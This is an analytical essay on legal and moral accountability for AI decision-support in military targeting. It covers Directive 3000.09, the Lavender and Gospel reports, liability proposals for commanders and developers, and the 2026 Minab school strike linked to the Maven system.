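Lyngaas reported that Directive 3000.09 was still in force in May 2026. That spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we follow the law and humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". His account is probably accurate for the final step, since an officer approves the strike, but it doesn't address who or what decided which targets the officer would see. Whether approving the strike gives the officer real control is a separate dispute.

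A Pentagon official made a more doubtful claim to Lyngaas, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require an operator in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator" and sets out how officials may approve one.

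Meanwhile, the department wants to move faster. Its 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, with workflows redesigned around what AI can currently do, according to Military Times. An earlier strategy, from 2023, listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its aims. Commanders must therefore take appropriate care while under pressure to act quickly. The number of nominations a commander clears in an hour is easy to count, but nobody has defined how much care is enough.

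The department may also struggle to notice when care was lacking. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but does not specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. At a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information to the reports.

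### Training on the system and checking the advice

Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to ensure, through training, that operators and commanders understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions. Designers must also use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. A language model would have trouble meeting this requirement because its explanations of its own assessments are unreliable.

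These provisions concern the system in general, and none of the four texts tells a commander what to do with a particular recommendation, such as whether he must open the supporting reports or reject a nomination he has no time to check. If the warehouse commander had completed his training and used approved software as intended, he could plausibly claim to have taken appropriate care even if he hadn't opened the reports. But if his training had covered misdated reports, a prosecutor could use it against him.

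The principles make it harder to blame the machine, although the law already left little room for that. Perhaps more usefully, they also place duties on the people who build, test and buy the software and train its users. If a service assigns an untrained officer to approve nominations, it has failed in its duty before he makes any decision. Official statements that put responsibility on the operator and the chain of command tend to omit these duties.

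A rule that settled the warehouse case would have to be much narrower than these principles. It might forbid approval until an officer had opened every cited report, and limit nominations per hour so that he had time to do so. The A Coruña text suggests putting accountability procedures into doctrine and rules of engagement, where such a rule would fit naturally. None of these published principles requires one, though some armed forces may already have one in their classified procedures.

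## The view that the commander is held responsible without real control

If a headquarters sets no limit on target nominations per hour, a commander may have to answer for decisions he has no real chance to make. Some critics think that, in practice, official statements about human responsibility only identify who will take the blame, without establishing whether that person could have prevented the harm.

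### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming human error. Yet the operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water level in one crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about a clogging pipe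 and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot cut out. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports concentrated on the crew.

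For decades, US aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as software took over most of the flying. Elish objects that responsibility stayed with the pilot while control spread to other people. The Pentagon's position that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command could have the same effect if an inquiry examines only the operator.

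Elish is writing about public perception, not legal liability, and she doesn't claim that the operators made no mistakes. She also doesn't think every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, technicians escaped blame when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, and an air strike on a shelter would be one.

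A division commander is a slightly odd fit for the role, though, because a general has a good deal of say over his own procedures, while reactor operators and pilots work under procedures that other people wrote. A captain on the night shift fits the role better.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when blame for a harm seems due but no one meets the conditions for bearing it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 when writing about machines that keep learning while in use. He argued that an operator is ordinarily responsible for misusing a machine, and a manufacturer for its defects. But a machine that changes its own rules through experience may do something neither could have predicted or prevented. Blaming them for it would be unjust, he argued, because they lacked enough control.

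Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined one that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, and they did not make its choice. The commander sent it into battle, but the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it seems to hold him responsible for the targets it chooses. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

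Most of this does not apply directly to a model that drafts estimates. Such a model usually does not keep learning from its users, and the warehouse commander chose the target, which Sparrow's commander never did. Formally, the human approval closes the responsibility gap. But the premise that blame presupposes control still applies, because a person can approve something without having much control over it.

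### What ninety seconds allows

The warehouse commander has 90 seconds per nomination. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, he can read about 360 words in that time, which might cover a short estimate but not the three intelligence reports behind it. Suppose a proper check, in which he opens the reports and asks the analyst a question or two, takes ten minutes. Checking all 40 nominations would take six hours and 40 minutes. He has one hour, so he can check six and must approve or reject the other 34 without checking them.

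If he picks the six at random, the chance that the warehouse is among them is 15 per cent. If four of the 40 nominations are wrong, his chance of finding even one of them is about 50 per cent. He would do better if he knew which ones were doubtful, but the drafts are all worded with equal confidence. He could also take the careful course and reject everything he had no time to check, but he would then have to explain why he had turned down 34 targets out of 40.

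He also has no control over the terms of the choice. The warehouse is presented to him as a depot that he can either strike, with four expected deaths, or leave alone. He isn't given the option of watching the building for another night, and he doesn't see a better target that the model ranked too low to include. He can reject every item on the list, but he has no influence over what goes into it. He also can't inspect how the model reached its assessment, which raises a separate question about what he could have known.

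Witnesses made a similar case to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. According to Military Times, she testified that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. Amnesty's Klasing added that a compressed process makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment.

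Information can matter more than time. The commission opened the hearing with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison probably had much less than 90 seconds, but he could see the man's face, whereas the warehouse commander has more time and only a description.

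The reported testimony is expert opinion, not measurement. Mysyshyn's example was Ukraine, where she said AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* gives comparable figures for platforms such as Delta, the country's digital battlefield map, with operational decisions taking under 30 minutes and tactical ones as little as five. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, which analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour around the clock. People still validate the targets, but it is impossible to tell how long they spend on each without knowing how many people share the work.

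Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes speed and scale in its definition of human control and says both should stay within people's cognitive capacities. It calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including generative AI, until states have put such safeguards in place.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed public account of approvals at this pace concerns Gaza. It rests largely on anonymous Israeli sources who spoke to the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call.

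+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in late 2023, describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to bomb. The article draws on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. A former officer said that a human looks over each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it. Another source, who had worked in the army's target-producing division, said staff felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated.

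Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told an interviewer that the division's AI had generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 fighting, compared with the roughly 50 a year the army had once produced in Gaza. The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or nearly 430 a day. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the military also claimed the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, while critics called the system unproven at best.

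In April 2024 the same outlets reported that, according to six intelligence officers, the army had used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Democracy Now! puts the number at up to 37,000. +972 Magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, reports that the officers who took 20 seconds to approve a target knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that many checked only that the target was a man.

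The 20-second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes one official who said he spent that long on each target "at this stage" and checked dozens a day. The quotation doesn't show whether someone made a fuller check at another stage. Even sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so unless he had a lot of other work, something other than a shortage of time kept the checks short, perhaps his instructions or a feeling that the machine had already done the checking.

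The error rate apparently comes from the military. Ynet reports, citing the same anonymous accounts, that an intelligence unit checked a random sample and put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent, after which the army approved its extensive use. The sample size and the exact criteria for a correct answer are unknown, though +972 calls the criteria lax. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not meet the army's definition of a militant, though the army did not necessarily attack them all.

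The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify targets independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each target. That last claim conflicts with the account of a source who told +972 that a general directive could authorise every strike expected to kill five civilians or fewer.

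On other points, the accounts given by the IDF and the officers may differ more in tone than in substance, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile them. A database that cross-references intelligence can also rate the people in it. The IDF was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they said they had done, and officers can skip independent checks that their army requires.

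RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which supports the doubts about accuracy but not the claims about approval times. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the official page for the September hearing, lists the original Lavender article among the documents submitted, but this doesn't verify the article's claims.

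+972 describes Lavender and the Gospel as systems that rank people and buildings by their likely links to armed groups, and none of these accounts describes either as a language model. A ranking gives the approving officer very little to read, whereas a drafted estimate gives him reasons and sources he could check if he had time. The Gaza reports are therefore useful evidence about fast approval, but not about how officers treat a written argument.

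### Who set the pace

The main reply is that somebody chose to work this way. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing". A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but he is to blame because he could have decided not to drive. Likewise, a commander who agrees to judge 40 nominations an hour, knowing that he can't, is responsible for agreeing. If a higher headquarters imposed the rate, the blame shifts to that headquarters, so there is still no gap in responsibility.

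Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace also told the commission that if commanders decide beforehand that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine is operating within limits that people set. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made the same point to +972 about Lavender, calling the ways the army used it "human decisions".

Elish's own cases support this reply. Managers kept Three Mile Island running despite the clogged pipe, and Airbus knew about the sensor problem, so there were other people to blame. Writers often treat the crumple zone and the responsibility gap as the same problem, but they are close to opposites. In a crumple zone, the wrong person takes the blame, or one person takes all of it when several deserve a share, whereas in a gap nobody deserves it. Evidence that a manager was negligent therefore strengthens the complaint about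 crumple zones and weakens the case for a gap.

Tracing blame to a person's earlier choice requires that he could have foreseen roughly this kind of harm when he made it. This is easy to show if he knew that one target in ten was wrong, and harder if a new model had done well in realistic tests. A fast pace can also be justified, for instance against missile launchers that are about to fire. If the pace was reasonable and the checks were as good as it allowed, a mistaken strike may be nobody's fault, in which case there is no responsibility gap because nobody deserves blame.

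The case is harder when nobody in particular decided on the pace. A defence ministry asks for speed, a programme office buys software that produces more targets, a corps headquarters sets a quota, and the division commander doesn't object. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's term for this, the problem of many hands. Each person's share of the blame may be small, and the officer whose name is on the approval is the easiest to identify.

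The reply mostly succeeds as a moral argument in the warehouse case. If the commander chose the rate himself, he can hardly complain that it left him no time. If his superiors imposed it over his objections, they bear most of the blame, but he shares it if he said nothing. The reply is much harder to apply in criminal law, because the superior who set the rate may never have heard of the warehouse, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that he intended the attack on it or knew anything about it.

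## The view that criminal liability should reach beyond the commander

Some lawyers want criminal law to reach people it now tends to miss, such as the superior who sets the rate of approvals or the official who buys the software. Scharf and Bazzy open with an example much like the warehouse case, in which a system flags a building as a weapons store and missiles hit it within minutes, but the building was sheltering displaced families. They argue that the programmers, procurement officers, operators and commanders could all be criminally responsible. Other writers would make prosecution easier, remove the need to prove fault, or make the state pay.

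### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat decision-support software as a "digital subordinate". The people who oversee it could then be guilty under the "should have known" test of command responsibility, without proof of intent or knowledge.

Some proponents of this view adapt a commander's three traditional duties to software. The duty to train subordinates becomes a duty to design and test the system to comply with the law of war, and to update it when errors appear. The duty to prevent violations becomes a duty to monitor the system and keep the ability to override it. For the duty to punish violations, they want investigators to use the system's records to find the people at fault. They do not propose disciplining the software itself, because it is not sentient.

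Scharf and Bazzy also broaden the meaning of "commander". When a system filters targets before an officer sees them, some of the officer's discretion passes to the people who chose the system's thresholds and training data. They therefore count developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders of different layers of the system. Under this definition, a prosecutor could charge the division commander, the official who bought the model and the engineer who connected it to the database over the warehouse strike. The prosecutor would have to prove that each of them should have known the model might misdate reports and failed to take reasonable measures.

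Command responsibility is difficult to apply to a model because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and a model that misdates a report has committed none. Without a crime, only a duty to supervise equipment carefully remains. That duty is sensible, but an officer can be negligent about a faulty radar without the radar being his subordinate. According to Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the guiding principles on autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons include a prohibition on anthropomorphism, or treating things as if they were people. The principles are not binding and do not address decision aids, but the warning applies to them too.

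Scharf and Bazzy reply that such software, unlike a weapon, shapes decisions within the chain of command. That is true, but the label would still produce odd results. Suppose two commanders approve strikes on shelters with equal carelessness, one relying on a report misdated by a captain and the other on a report misdated by a model. Because the captain made an honest mistake, the first commander has probably committed no war crime, while under the label the second could go to prison. Both commanders did the same thing, so it is hard to see why the source of the error should matter so much.

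### Accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator"

Under Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal, someone who knowingly relies on a system in a way that makes unlawful attacks more likely would be an accessory to the resulting crimes, and the software would be a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. ICC prosecutors charged him as a principal in a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro, but in 2014 the judges convicted him only as an accessory, partly because he had supplied weapons. On Scharf and Bazzy's reading, the court found him guilty because he knowingly contributed and the results were foreseeable, without requiring that he directly intended to commit the crimes.

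Accessory liability could reach a superior who demands 40 decisions an hour, because he may know that his officers have no time to check the model's recommendations. Scharf and Bazzy add that it would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works.

But the Katanga judgment gives them less support than they suggest. The judges convicted Katanga under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute, which covers contributions to a crime by "a group of persons acting with a common purpose". A contributor who does not share that purpose must at least know that the group intends to commit the crime. Katanga supplied weapons to fighters who meant to attack civilians. A language model has no intentions, so its user cannot know of a criminal one. Rethinking SLIC, a legal website, describes the same obstacle for autonomous weapons. If the officers in a targeting cell intend to bomb civilians, Article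 25(3)(d) already covers anyone who knowingly helps them.

Scharf and Bazzy are also inconsistent about the state of mind they require. They first describe people who "knowingly" rely on risky systems, but later include those who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. Under the second standard, a procurement officer who never read the test report could be liable as an accessory.

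Neither proposal seems necessary for one of Scharf and Bazzy's examples. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that the strike would have to destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy argue that reliance on the tool complicates accountability, but the estimate was evidently good enough to find him, and the military had warning of the harm. The existing law on direct liability covers whether the officers knowingly launched a clearly excessive attack.

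### Whether judges can make the change themselves

Scharf and Bazzy doubt that states would agree to a new treaty, so they want judges to adapt existing rules. They argue that governments are increasingly reluctant to accept limits on their security policy, and that reopening the Geneva Conventions could weaken them.

However, Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly, forbids them to extend it by analogy and gives the accused the benefit of any ambiguity. This protects people from punishment for acts that were not criminal when they committed them. Scharf and Bazzy themselves call AI systems "analogous to subordinates", so it is hard to avoid the objection that treating these systems as subordinates extends the law by analogy.

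They might answer that the rule concerns the definitions of crimes, whereas command responsibility is a way of being liable for a crime. Lawyers disagree about how far the rule extends. But the article on command responsibility refers to crimes committed by "forces" under a commander's control, and a court that counted software as "forces" would remove the doctrine's central condition.

A national parliament could do this more cleanly by creating an offence of recklessly, or even negligently, approving an unlawful attack. The offence would apply only to future conduct and would treat the two careless commanders alike, whether a captain or a model misdated the report. It would also suit countries outside the ICC.

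### A presumption that the commander can rebut

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, keeps the focus on commanders but proposes a "rebuttable presumption of recklessness" for those who authorise a high-risk decision-support system or fail to prevent its use. They would be liable for a resulting war crime unless they could show that they had deployed the system with due diligence. Cho proposes this because the opacity and biases of these systems make it difficult to prove what a commander knew or intended.

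In the warehouse case, the commander might produce test results, his staff's training records and evidence that someone had regularly checked a sample of the drafts. A court would first have to decide whether a model that only writes estimates counts as high-risk. The answer should probably depend on how the headquarters uses the model, since the same model can write both a summary of fuel stocks and a target nomination.

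Cho maintains that the proposal still bases liability on fault. This fairly answers the charge that it imposes strict liability, because a diligent commander is not liable. But it does not settle the objection that the proposal conflicts with the presumption of innocence. Article 66 of the Rome Statute requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Article 67 protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal".

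Cho describes the change as a shift in the "evidentiary burden", and its effect depends on what the commander would have to show. If he only has to point to some evidence of care, which the prosecutor must then disprove, the conflict with the presumption of innocence is fairly mild, though Article 67 may forbid even that. If he has to prove his diligence, judges could convict him while still doubting his guilt. National courts have more freedom, and in 1988 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal law may use presumptions within reasonable limits.

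The presumption would also be of limited use at the ICC, even if the court allowed it. Recklessness is probably not enough for most war crimes there, so a prosecutor who relied on the presumption alone would still lose. The presumption would help more in a court that followed the Yugoslav tribunal's approach.

The proposals lead to different results when the facts of the warehouse case change. The table shows the commander's likely position if a court had fully adopted each proposal, using the stronger form of Cho's.

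| What the commander did | As superior of a "digital subordinate" (Scharf and Bazzy) | As accessory (Scharf and Bazzy) | Under the presumption (Cho) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He opened the reports, and the wrong date looked plausible | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, if he can show this |
| He approved the strike unread and had missed a circular about misdated reports | Probably guilty | Guilty only if "should have known" is enough | Probably guilty |
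| He approved the strike unread after reading the circular | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| He says he opened the reports, but nobody can tell | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |

In the last row, nobody can reconstruct what happened, so the side with the burden of proof loses. The main strength of Cho's idea is that commanders would therefore have a strong reason to keep good records. The main danger is that an innocent commander might be convicted because a server had failed.

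### Strict liability

Strict liability would remove the differences between the rows, because it does not depend on fault. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Williams and Westlake (2025) propose it for developers of lethal autonomous weapons, to promote responsible development. Scharf and Bazzy say the proposal relies on extended joint criminal enterprise, a Yugoslav tribunal doctrine that makes members of a criminal group liable for crimes outside their plan that were a foreseeable result of it. They object that foreseeability is itself a kind of fault, so the doctrine does not support strict liability. They add that the ICC has never applied the doctrine, and that the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes found that it was not part of customary law in 1975.

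Swart (2023), in *Constructing "Electronic Liability" for International Crimes*, goes further and would hold the machine itself liable, along with any humans prosecutors could identify. A prosecutor would have to prove that the machine caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault. Swart writes mainly about autonomous agents, though her definition includes semi-autonomous ones. In the warehouse case, convicting the model would require proof that it introduced the wrong date and that the date led to the strike. If the error was already in the database, the model might be acquitted.

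Swart prefers this to command responsibility partly because of Human Rights Watch's concern that it may be unjust to hold commanders liable for machines they could not sufficiently control. She also worries that liability based on knowledge would encourage people to avoid finding out what their systems are doing.

In an early ruling in the Bemba case, the court said that the Rome Statute "does not endorse the concept of strict liability". Swart reads this as a statement about individuals, which leaves the position of machines open. She would amend the Statute to cover legal persons and AI explicitly. In defence of treating a machine as a legal person, she points out that companies are already legal persons, that New Zealand has given legal personality to some lands and rivers, and that an Argentine judge gave it to an orangutan in 2015.

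These examples show that the law can treat almost anything as a person, but not that punishing a model would achieve much. Swart suggests fines, combined with guarantees that the harm will not happen again. A model has no money, so its maker or the army would have to pay. Swart partly intends this, since she wants the "unseen" manufacturer or programmer to bear the consequences, but fining the manufacturer directly would be simpler. Her amendment would also face political obstacles. Seven-eighths of the member states would have to ratify it, and when states drafted the Statute in 1998, they rejected a French-led proposal to give the ICC jurisdiction even over companies.

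Her argument about deterrence is stronger. She quotes from a 1944 California case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, in which a judge argued that responsibility should fall where it would most effectively reduce the danger, even if nobody had been negligent. But that case was about compensation, while a war crime conviction also condemns someone, and Chatham House argues that the gravity of the label "international crime" counts against liability without fault. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and says that nobody should be criminally liable when this happens.

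### Making the state pay

Crootof proposes instead holding states responsible for serious violations of the law of war, which she calls war torts. A tort is a civil wrong, and the usual remedy is compensation. She argues for strict liability when autonomous weapons cause these violations.

States already owe reparation under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001. The claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and broke an international obligation. Attribution is usually easy, even when an officer has exceeded his instructions. The state must then end the violation and repair the harm. In the warehouse case, Iran or any other injured state would not need to work out whether the clerk, the staff officer or the commander was most at fault, as long as they all worked for the same government.

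Proving a breach is harder because it depends on whether the commander took feasible precautions. If strict liability applied to decision aids as well as autonomous weapons, a state that hit a shelter would have to compensate the families regardless of how careful the commander had been.

States have sometimes paid compensation without admitting a breach of international law. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook it for a fighter descending to attack, although the ship's computerised combat system had correctly recorded it as climbing. No American officer stood trial. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims to settle a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. The settlement came nearly eight years after the attack, and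 because of it the court never ruled on whether the attack was lawful.

This remedy has other limits. The victims usually depend on their own government to bring the claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Taxpayers bear the cost, while the officer who set the pace of the strikes may even be promoted. Still, strict state liability would make striking more targets more expensive, which criminal trials do not. If an army used software to strike more targets, the state would have to compensate the victims of every additional honest mistake.

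### Whether a wider circle sharpens responsibility

Scharf and Bazzy believe that extending liability beyond the commander keeps responsibility from being lost when many people contribute to a decision. They argue that "responsibility must follow influence", especially when human review has become a formality. In principle they are right that adding a defendant, such as an engineer, need not make the commander or anyone else less guilty.

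In practice, extending liability to developers may make both them and commanders harder to convict. The commander can say that he relied on the developer's tests, and the developer can say that the commander should have read the reports. Swart cites another difficulty: teams write large programs, and no member knows the whole program. Treating an engineer as a commander is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of effective control, since an engineer who left the project two years before the strike could neither prevent it nor punish anyone for it.

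A narrower version, which Swart attributes to Geoffrey Corn, extends command responsibility to the procurement officials who bring a weapon into service, but not to technicians or legal advisers. This version is more promising because such an official makes an identifiable decision. Suppose he accepts the model after tests show that it misdates one report in fifty, and keeps the result from the officers who will use it. Charging him would place responsibility on someone who knew about the defect and hid it from the people who could have guarded against it. If the model had passed sound tests and he had shared everything he knew, charging him would add a defendant who was not at fault.

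## The strike on the Minab school

The closest real case to the invented warehouse is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. US intelligence still listed the building as a military facility, and the listing passed through the Maven Smart System before the attack. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its findings, so most of the detail comes from anonymous officials.

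### The attack and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that was once part of the military compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that missiles hit the school twice on a weekday morning. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), which quotes the mission's report, the first missile struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base.

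The mission attributed the strike to the United States partly because no other party to the war has Tomahawk missiles. MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* explains that the mission also relied on press reports of a preliminary American inquiry, so its finding is not fully independent of the inquiry's.

Counts of the dead differ. Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, also cites an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Mehr News Agency's *Iran’s military chief vows to avenge Minab martyrs blood* gives 175. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives 168 dead, including 123 children. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review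 of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults. Since 168 appears both as a total and as a number of children, somebody has probably mistaken one for the other. Counts of 120 and 123 children recur most often.

American leaders have conceded little in public. According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

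### How the school stayed on the target list

The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who described how small failures accumulated.

The earliest failure began long before the war. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017. By 2018 the walls were brightly painted and there was a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged them, but in a tool that was not connected to the main database planners use to select targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* identifies that database as MIDB, a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose automated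 replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that this shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and match them to the aims of an operation, but Maven did much of that work in minutes. The Minab site was entered into the system with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

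Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff looked at the site before the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. The officials said that planners had also chosen not to involve the group. The group's review had become routine but was never mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake. Target vetting, a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, is also optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone at Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign.

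The shortage of time explains less than it seems to. Time was probably short because nobody had set aside people to check old entries, and the staff cuts made that worse. If a proper check takes ten minutes, as in the warehouse example, 1,000 targets need about 167 hours of work. Twenty officers could finish that in a little over eight hours, and a theatre headquarters has far more than twenty. Albergotti also notes that a simple internet search might have turned up the school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings.

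According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. This is compatible with the account of the stale record, but it would mean that someone was considering this particular building shortly before the attack. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the claim, so the claim needs better support. If the claim is true, the warnings matter more to the question of guilt than anything reported about AI.

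### Competing accounts of the AI's part

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who built the target lists. He wrote that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, because computer-vision software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

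| Who spoke | Account of the AI's part | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and people familiar with the campaign, to Albergotti (March) | Human analysts missed the school | They spoke within 18 days of the strike |
| The Decoder | Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day | It names no source for this figure |
| Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry, to Bloomberg (September) | Some personnel relied too much on Maven | Unnamed, and the findings are unpublished |
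| A Palantir spokesperson, to Bloomberg (September) | The company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and no evidence shows its software was at fault | The company has a commercial and possibly a legal interest |

The accounts from March and September conflict less than the headlines suggest. People failed to correct the record, and others later trusted software to catch the error. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on the reliance on software, because its sources were closer to the evidence and spoke after months of inquiry. It does not contradict Albergotti's account of the failure to correct the record.

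Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven had not done so before, at least not in the same way, and that the personnel had been counting on a check that did not exist.

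None of this establishes what Claude did. The figure of 1,000 suggested targets may be a looser version of the Washington Post's similar claim about Maven, "powered by Claude". Even if Claude helped to rank that day's targets, it may not have processed the Minab entry, which was wrong before Anthropic existed. If Claude summarised the file, it might have repeated the old classification in new wording, but nobody has shown that it wrote anything about the site.

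### The UN mission's legal finding

In September the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to press reports quoting its reasoning, the mission found that the Americans had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found that they had acted recklessly, striking the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence already showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

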